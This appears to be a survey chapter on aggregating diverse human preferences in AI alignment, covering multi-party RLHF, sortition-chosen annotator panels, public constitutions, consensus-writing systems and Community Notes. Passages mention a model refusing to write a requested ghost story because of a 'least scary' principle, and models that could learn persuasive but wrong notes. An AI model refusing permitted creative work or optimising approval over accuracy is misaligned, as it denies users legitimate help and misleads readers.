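Splitting annotators into groups leaves less data for each group. Zhong and colleagues address this problem with a theory of multi-party RLHF, in which developers know which party made each comparison and must produce one policy for all parties. They assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, and that the parties differ along only *r* underlying dimensions, where *r* is much smaller than *d*. Developers can then use data from every party to estimate those dimensions, and need each party's own data only to estimate how that party weights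 them.

The method estimates every party's reward along with a range of rewards that would also fit the data. It judges each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those ranges, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest. This caution stops the policy from relying on answers that seem good only because few people compared them. With *M* parties and *n* comparisons from each, the loss of welfare is, with high probability, at most proportional to

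$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and *C*\* is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's answers poorly. The middle term is the cost of finding the shared dimensions, and it shrinks as more parties contribute. Halving the loss takes about four times as many comparisons. Zhong and colleagues prove this bound for Nash welfare and apply the same approach to the average and maximin.

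In the theory, the zero point of the rewards is given. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward to keep it positive, and note that a different constant can change which policy is best. In the running example, adding 1 to everybody's utility raises the Nash policy's share of blunt advice from 75 to 100 per cent.

It also takes the parties as given and counts them equally, whatever their size. If the 55 people who prefer blunt advice count as one party and the other 45 as five parties of nine, the average over parties favours gentle advice, by 0.275 to 0.25. Splitting a party this way doesn't change what maximin picks, but grouping people differently can. If developers group people by age and every age group divides 55 to 45, each group's average utility from blunt advice is 0.595. Maximin over age groups then picks blunt advice, because the group averages hide the 45 people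 it was meant to protect.

### Guarantees for groups that overlap

People belong to several groups at once. A nurse over 60 is both a nurse and an older person, but can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group quickly becomes impractical, because 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) offer a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) that avoids this problem.

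For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, GLHF keeps one lottery over the answers for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups. The user compares two answers, and the algorithm updates the lottery and the mixing weight of each of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no group prefers any fixed lottery to this policy on average. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions of the previous section, NLHF's limit on distortion then holds for every group as well as for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL constraint allows the policy to give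 it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing.

GLHF compares each group's welfare with the best that one fixed lottery could give that group, whereas maximin compares groups with one another. GLHF therefore doesn't require deciding whether one group's 0.3 is worth more than another's, and no group can make everyone else's answers worse just by being hard to please. Within a group, though, the guarantee still averages people's utilities on an assumed common scale. It also gives little protection to people whose group membership doesn't help predict what they want.

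The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison from each person in the training data, then used other people's ratings to measure welfare in six overlapping groups, including groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. Average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, so that group got roughly 93 and 78 per cent of its benchmark, respectively. Choosing coffees at random gave a distortion of 1.12, so NLHF served its worst-off group less well than chance, although it raised average welfare across the population.

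These are real people's tastes, so the test is more informative than one where GPT-4 follows a one-line instruction. But the researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed, after looking at a reserved tenth of the data, and they trained no language model. The simulated comparisons in the main test also followed the ratings without noise, a case for which the theory provides no guarantee. With noise at η = 4, the figures were similar (1.09 and 1.27).

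GLHF avoids most of the conflict by giving different people different answers, so it can't help when everyone must receive the same one. For shared policies, Brodkey and colleagues cite Latham and Moharrami (2026), who maximise the population's welfare while guaranteeing each protected group a minimum level. In the running example, a floor of 0.15 for the 45 people who prefer gentle advice would allow blunt advice 75 per cent of the time and keep average utility at 0.50, almost exactly the Nash result. No policy in this example could guarantee both groups more than 0.27. A floor lowers the majority's utility only as much as is needed to meet it, but developers have to choose its level and need comparable utilities to know whether they have met it.

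## Does it matter who gives the feedback?

The voting rules and objectives discussed so far start from a given set of annotators. Choosing different annotators can change the result even when the rule stays the same. Suppose graduates make up 40 per cent of the population in the running example, and 40 per cent of graduates prefer blunt advice to gentle advice, compared with 65 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 55 per cent of the population prefer blunt advice. If a developer recruits annotators through a website where 70 per cent of the workers are graduates, 47.5 per cent of the annotators prefer blunt advice, and the majority switches to gentle advice.

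A developer could correct this by choosing annotators who match the population, or by giving more weight to the labels of under-represented groups. Both assume that people who sign up want the same things as similar people who don't. Neither changes how training combines the labels. Ordinary RLHF would still rank gentle advice first even with a perfectly representative panel, because gentle advice has the higher Borda score.

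### Choosing a panel by lottery

Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery so that it matches the population on stated characteristics. Governments use it to set up citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations run such panels, in over 25 countries. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

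Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so organisers set quotas for the final panel. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Organisers want to give every volunteer the same chance of selection, but the quotas nearly always rule this out. If 70 of 100 volunteers are graduates and a panel of ten must include exactly four graduates, each graduate has a 5.7 per cent chance of a place and everyone else has a 20 per cent chance.

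Flanigan and colleagues' LEXIMIN algorithm applies the leximin principle from the previous section to the volunteers' chances of selection, making the smallest chance as large as the quotas allow. If the quota allowed anywhere from three to five graduates, LEXIMIN would always choose five, because that raises each graduate's chance to 7.1 per cent. Fairness to the volunteers therefore brings the panel's make-up closer to the pool's. In the running example, the panel's expected support for blunt advice would be 52.5 per cent instead of 55.

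When the quotas cover several characteristics, there are far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats until no other panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the lottery.

Older algorithms picked members one at a time and checked only that the quotas still seemed reachable. Flanigan and colleagues used ten real pools to compare LEXIMIN with the algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so the average chance of being chosen was 6.4 per cent. The lowest chance for any volunteer was no more than 0.03 per cent under the old algorithm, compared with 2.6 per cent under LEXIMIN.

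### A dataset that records who the annotators are

Developers can't apply quotas to feedback unless they know who gave it, and most public datasets don't record this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific. Each person described their background and values, then held several conversations with language models, some on controversial subjects. They saw answers from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. It covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models and includes British and American samples designed to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The full dataset still over-represents white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

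Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate letting some people choose a model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, found each group's highest-rated model, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly. Groups of 100 American men chose worse for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from the full sample.

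Groups of 100 white Americans, however, seemed to make slightly better choices for the population on average than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A developer who checked only average ratings would see no reason to recruit a more diverse group.

Even the model that Americans chose most often was their favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. However, a model can be few people's favourite and still beat every rival head-to-head.

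These experiments involved choosing among finished models. They show that it can matter who gives the feedback, but they don't show what happens when developers train a model on different people's feedback.

### Training on a citizens' panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this with a method called democratic preference optimisation (DemPO). They started with the 1,394 people in PRISM who had usable ratings and used LEXIMIN to draw a panel that resembled American adults. The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10 per cent of its target had 145 members.

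DemPO has two versions. One trains only on the panel's comparisons, and the other trains on everyone's but weights each annotator by their chance of selection. Let L<sub>i</sub>(θ) be the average DPO loss on annotator *i*'s comparisons for a model with parameters θ, let p<sub>i</sub> be that person's chance of selection, and let *S* be a panel of *k* people. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reweighted}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} p_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

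The lottery puts annotator *i* on the panel with probability p<sub>i</sub>, so the first loss, averaged over every panel it could draw, equals the second. Both losses average each person's comparisons first, so nobody gains influence by supplying more comparisons.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, starting from versions not yet trained to hold conversations. They trained comparison copies on the whole unweighted pool and on PRISM's American sample. Every copy received 3,538 updates.

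They judged the models against 75 principles that a sample of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write for *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers shuffled before each ranking. The table gives the results for the largest model. The score is how many of the four other answers an answer beat, on average.

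| Training data | Annotators | Training pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel-trained model beat the model trained on the unweighted pool 61.8 per cent of the time, and the reweighted model beat it 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same at all three sizes. It was also the same whether Sana and colleagues combined the judge's rankings by Borda's, Copeland's or Kemeny's rule, or by any of three statistical models, including Bradley-Terry.

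### How much of the gain comes from representation?

Part of the gain in the 61.8 per cent result could come from repeated training on the same data rather than from whose preferences the model learned. All the models had the same number of updates, but the panel supplied only about a tenth as many pairs as the whole pool. Its model therefore went through its data about 20 times, while the two models trained on the whole pool went through theirs twice. The model trained on PRISM's small American sample went through its data about 12 times, and it also beat both whole-pool models.

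Sana and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the models trained on small datasets had changed more. They retrained those two models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as the other models' did, and the order stayed the same. But the panel's model still went through its data about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained on feedback from 145 people drawn at random from the pool, and the paper reports no result for such a model.

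The reweighted model's results also cast doubt on representation as the main cause. If it were, the reweighted model should do about as well as a typical panel's model, because its loss is the average of the losses for all possible panels and it learned from ten times as much data. But it barely beat the unweighted model. Even that small gain may not come entirely from representation, because reweighting also removed the extra influence that prolific annotators had on the unweighted model.

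Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, which may also have been a lucky draw. In a population that prefers blunt to gentle advice by 55 to 45, about one in nine random panels of 145 people would have a majority for gentle advice. The paper's margins of error cover variation in the questions or the judge's rankings, but not in who sat on the panel or in the training run.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. The quotas matched the panel to the American mix of ages, religions and so on, but didn't require its members to be American. They also applied to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of older people but hardly any older women. It is therefore odd that this panel's model beat the one trained on Americans' feedback 57.6 per cent of the time in a test that used principles Americans had chosen.

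Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN helped by protecting people with rare combinations of characteristics. But it protects only their chance of being selected. The model learns only from the 145 people on the panel, however fair the lottery was. The study shows that developers can train a model on feedback from a citizens' panel, but it is weak evidence that matching the panel to the population improved the model.

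### What an automated judge can establish

Using GPT-5.2 as the judge made it possible to collect 15,000 rankings. Its repeated rankings of the same answers were similar, with an average correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical. The order in which it read the answers made little difference. It ranked the answer in any given position first between 17.9 and 22.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if order had no effect.

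The judge preferred the longer answer 53.7 per cent of the time. This preference is too small to explain the panel's lead, but it is larger than the reweighted model's advantage over the unweighted one. If reweighting made the answers slightly longer, length could explain some of that advantage.

Consistency also doesn't show that the judge was right. Sana and colleagues cite evidence that strong language models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But a judge could reach that average while agreeing with some groups much more than others, and a study of representation needs to rule this out. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions, so its reading of each principle affected both the questions and the judgments.

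The principles add to the difficulty because many of them describe qualities that nearly everyone wants in an answer, such as being truthful, respectful or easy to understand. Models that had only just begun to learn conversation could score better on these by writing more fluently, without becoming any closer to American values. In a stronger test, a representative sample of Americans would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

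### Letting the public choose the principles

Huang and colleagues, at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, had themselves trained a model on those 75 principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, to submit 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

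To choose among these, they sorted the participants into groups according to how they had voted. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement, as Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities, and both groups count equally whatever their size. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, it has about 72 per cent support overall but scores only 0.36. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, which requires about 85 per cent support in each group if both support it equally.

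*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The threshold is much stricter than a majority, and it lets either group block a statement. But it offers little protection to a minority spread thinly across both groups, or to one too small to form its own group. It also excludes most questions on which people disagree. Participants split over a statement that a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty and over a statement that it should do the reverse, so neither was included.

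The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They aimed for 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which they called the Standard constitution. The two documents share about half their ideas. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it shouldn't.

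Huang and colleagues then used Constitutional AI to train one model on each constitution. Instead of using human labels about harm, they had a language model choose between pairs of answers, guided by the constitution's principles. The models still learned to be helpful from human comparisons. The data and settings were otherwise identical.

The experiment therefore tests public input and does not change how RLHF combines judgements. The public's votes decided which principles the model learned from, but Huang and colleagues say they left the model to resolve conflicts between those principles. Merging duplicate principles still affected the balance, because an idea that appears in several principles gets more weight in training. The Standard constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. Near-copies of an answer can shift a Borda score in a similar way.

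| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable. Elo scores come from people's choices between the models' answers, and a gap of 22 points means people choose the higher-scoring model's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The gap could favour either model, because the measure is "harmfulness" in the paper's table but "harmlessness" in its text.

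The clearest difference was in social bias. On BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, neither model leaned further left or right than the other, but the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

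These results show that changing the principles can change a model, but not that it matters who chose them. A small group of developers who cared about disability and impartiality might have produced the same improvement. Testing whether it matters who chooses would require having an unrepresentative group write a constitution through the same process.

The study also didn't directly measure how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the standard model wrote a very scary story about death when asked, but the public model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." People who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may not have been thinking of users who ask for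 a ghost story. The researchers suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour before they vote.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers instead of general rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a model should do. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

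OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A language model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure depends on how one model interprets a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could rank the answers differently. It also notes that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training, and not because the written rules matched their views.

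OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules. In one approach, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the public's rankings. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether the reasons people had written supported those changes. The researcher noticed that people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed.

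OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, accepting some, postponing others, and rejecting the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, the accepted changes included new wording on political content, while OpenAI held back proposals to allow erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks that participants judging single answers wouldn't see, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason for caution, but it means the public only advised the company, which made the final decisions. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

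The exercise changed the written rules, but OpenAI didn't report training a model on the new rules and measuring the difference. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier OpenAI post, reported that the company's models had become better at following the Spec. If so, new rules probably affect what users see, but only a comparison before and after the change could show by how much.

HyperAI's *CA-1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a listing of the data's public release, gives 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts by 1,012 people, or about 17 per prompt. Several people ranked the same four answers, which is rare in ordinary RLHF data. Researchers could also use these rankings to count how often majority preferences form a cycle, and how often Borda's rule and Copeland's rule pick different answers.

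In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs contested prompts with criteria drawn from a crowd's values. Scores calculated from the criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back, and differed between models in the GPT-5 family. Those differences don't show that public input changed any of the models, but researchers could use the same scores to compare a model's behaviour before and after a change to its rules.

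## Can a model be trained to write what opposing groups accept?

The Polis process behind Anthropic's public constitution kept only statements that both groups of voters supported. A language model could instead write new statements that people on both sides might accept. Democratic theory and practice suggest two possible aims for the model, deliberation and bridging. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and look for a position that those with different views can endorse. Bridging, as in the group-aware consensus score used with Polis, gives more credit for approval from people who usually disagree than for equal approval from people who think alike.

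Both approaches can add to the list of options, which voting theory normally takes as fixed. In the running example, suppose a model wrote a fourth answer that was frank but kind, and everyone ranked it first. Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules would all choose it, so developers would no longer have to decide between blunt and gentle advice.

### Predicting each person's approval

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained an early system of this kind at DeepMind. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and recruited 3,211 people in Britain. In groups of four or five, people wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system then followed three steps:

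1. The language model read the question and the group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read each candidate alongside one person's opinion and predicted how much that person would agree with it. It did this for everyone in the group.
3. A social welfare function combined the predictions, and the system returned the candidate with the highest welfare.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model on statements that earlier participants rated highly for quality. They trained the reward model on pairs of statements, using each person's ratings to identify which one that person agreed with more. They used no reinforcement learning, so the welfare function mainly affected which finished statement people saw, not how the model wrote.

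Groups preferred the system's statements to those from versions of Chinchilla that were only prompted more than 70 per cent of the time. People preferred the best of its statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time, though members had not written those opinions to win agreement. On questions that divided the group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's support 41 per cent of the time.

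Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Choosing the best of 16 candidates added 0.12. On unfamiliar topics, fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.35 and choosing the best candidate added 0.26.

Bakker and colleagues also compared the average (utilitarian) welfare function with Nash welfare and the minimum. Statements chosen to maximise the minimum did not please the least satisfied person most, although that would be expected if the choice of function mattered. The only statistically significant difference was that the utilitarian statements did better by the least satisfied person. The researchers suggest that their utilitarian version already raised the lowest ratings, which left little for the other functions to improve.

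The reward model may be another reason for the null result. It learned only from comparisons, so its scores had no natural zero and, as with MaxMin-RLHF, the lowest score may not have belonged to the least satisfied person. The result therefore shows that replacing one welfare function with another in a working system may not have the effect that the new function's definition suggests, but it doesn't show that welfare functions are interchangeable.

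### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under ideal conditions. The study had 5,734 participants, all in Britain.

The Habermas Machine also writes 16 candidates, but its reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants rank themselves, and the Schulze method again picks a winner. The participants then write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce revised statements for a final vote.

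The Schulze method resolves cycles by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the winner's support in its narrowest victory. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back. In the earlier cycle, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. A's chain to B has a strength of 60, but B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 70, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, so it wins. Adding an exact copy of a statement doesn't split its support, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates.

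The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

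Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people's positions moved closer together. They subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

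Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no change, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the effect. The machine may not be essential, since positions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, although this finding was exploratory. Agreement rose similarly in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population. Support there for reducing the prison population grew from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

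### Can agreement hide a minority's views?

A statement can win broad support by leaving out what some people wanted. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits, another wanted them in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. According to the system's statement, the limits were "currently appropriate" and there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution. The statement included some of the arguments for lower limits but left out the demand for them, which two of the three participants had made in some form.

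The Habermas Machine's statements reflected minority opinions on average. Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that the minority's criticism had some effect. But the measure is based on how similar the texts are, so it doesn't show whether minority members felt that the statement represented them. Outside raters found no clear difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority's view.

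The evidence against the charge of vagueness is better. The same raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. In the earlier study, the researchers sometimes left out a participant's opinion without saying so. Those participants agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. If the system had been writing pleasant generalities, leaving out someone's opinion should have made little difference to how much they agreed.

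These are averages, and the Schulze method guarantees a minority very little. It always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the running example, that is the blunt advice, which 45 of the 100 people like least. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slim majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it.

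They propose a requirement called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group *T* of the *n* participants can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to it, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

where μ(S) is the probability that the model writes a statement from *S*, and ε is a margin for error. Larger groups need a smaller set of alternatives. A statement that no group can block is in the core.

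In the running example, suppose the model writes blunt advice (A), gentle advice (B) and a refusal (C) equally often, and ε is zero. The 45 people who dislike A all prefer B and C, which together have a probability of 0.67. They need more than 0.55, so they can block A. Everyone together can block C, because they all prefer B. No group can block B, so only gentle advice remains. But if the model wrote blunt advice half the time, the 45 could no longer block it, and the other 55 could block gentle advice. As with Borda's rule, the result depends on what the model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to accept that starting point.

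They tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for people with different characteristics, and no real group has yet voted in such a test. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the core. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground came close to the core, but did worse when the model was poorly matched to the population.

Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice in 2023 as a way to produce a set of statements instead of a single one for everyone. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, says the set represents people's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. The method uses one query to have a language model write a statement that would suit many of the people not yet represented, and another to estimate how much a given person would agree with a statement. In a set of 20 statements for the running example, each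 would stand for five people, so 11 would favour blunt advice and nine gentle advice. The set includes the minority's view, but someone still has to decide what to do with the statements.

Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for it may work against the theory the Habermas Machine is named after. The system's developers reply that a group statement can record disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set up a later vote. This is a good answer if the system writes such statements when people disagree, but rewarding endorsement alone doesn't ensure that it will.

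### Training on Community Notes

Community Notes, which the social network X launched in 2021, applies bridging on a large scale. Users write notes that add context to posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which to show. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that it predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

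Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i<sub>u</sub> is the user's own tendency. The product f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub> is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

Suppose, for simplicity, that μ and i<sub>u</sub> are zero and that users fall into two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. The first camp contains 80 per cent of the raters. Everyone in it finds one note helpful, and nobody in the other camp does. This gives i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>n</sub> = 1 and i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 0, so the note's score, i<sub>n</sub>, is 0.5. A second note that 70 per cent of each camp finds helpful scores 0.7. The second note ranks higher despite having less total support, because its support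 doesn't depend on viewpoint.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training language models on this signal and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a note, calculate the expected i<sub>n</sub>, and use that as the reward. They warned that a model trained only on this score could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, much as Borda's rule can favour bland answers, or learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. To discourage blandness, they suggested also rewarding novelty. The paper reports no training run. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which measure popularity and not approval across a divide.)

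Researchers have tested AI-written notes, which is different from testing the proposed training. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes by an AI writer with 1,332 by people on the same posts. Community Notes rated 13 per cent of the AI's notes helpful and 1 per cent unhelpful, compared with 18 and 4 per cent of people's notes. A smaller share of the AI's notes received either rating, but about 92 per cent of those that did were rated helpful, compared with 81 per cent for people's notes. Cautious writing could explain this pattern, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

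Across the whole platform, 18 per cent of AI notes reached helpful status, more than double the rate for people, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). That comparison doesn't control for which posts received notes, so AI writers may have picked posts where agreement was easier to reach. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

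Approval from both sides also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The journalism magazine CJR reported that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, but its own check found many AI notes that were inaccurate or missed crucial context. A model trained on the ratings could learn to repeat mistakes that raters don't notice.

### From consensus statements to a general assistant

The DeepMind experiments show that a model can write statements that small groups with different views accept, and that people prefer these statements to reasonable alternatives. Developers of a general assistant could use part of this method by training a reward model to predict different people's reactions and using it to choose among several answers. Conitzer and colleagues had proposed something similar, and these experiments tested the central steps with people instead of simulated voters.

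However, the system worked under much easier conditions than an assistant does. It was given the opinions of the people its statements were meant to satisfy, and it did less well with people whose opinions it hadn't been given. An assistant usually has little information about its user and none about the views of other people its answer may affect. The groups also had no more than five members, and finding a statement that suits everyone is likely to get harder as a group grows.

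An assistant's task is often different too. A statement about speed limits can mention several positions, but an assistant asked to draft a complaint has to choose a tone. On factual questions, agreement is the wrong target. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system only seeks common ground among people who are already informed.

The approach therefore seems most promising for contested questions where an assistant is supposed to describe a debate or suggest a compromise. Even there, writing better options won't always remove the need for a voting rule. On 59 per cent of the questions that divided groups of at most five people, the 2022 system found no statement that everyone in the group supported.

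## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

The methods described so far mostly assume that people report their true preferences. But an annotator who understands how training combines judgements may get a model they prefer by giving false ones.

### How a false ranking can pay

In the running example, gentle advice (B) has the highest Borda score when annotators rank honestly. The 55 annotators who prefer blunt advice (A) can lower that score by pretending to prefer a refusal (C) to B. In RLHF, they would do this by choosing C whenever they compare it with B.

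| Reports | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | B |
| 30 of the 55 report A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.375 | B |
| 40 of the 55 report A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.425 | A |
| All 55 report A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| All 55 report A, C, B and the 45 report C, B, A | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.725 | C |

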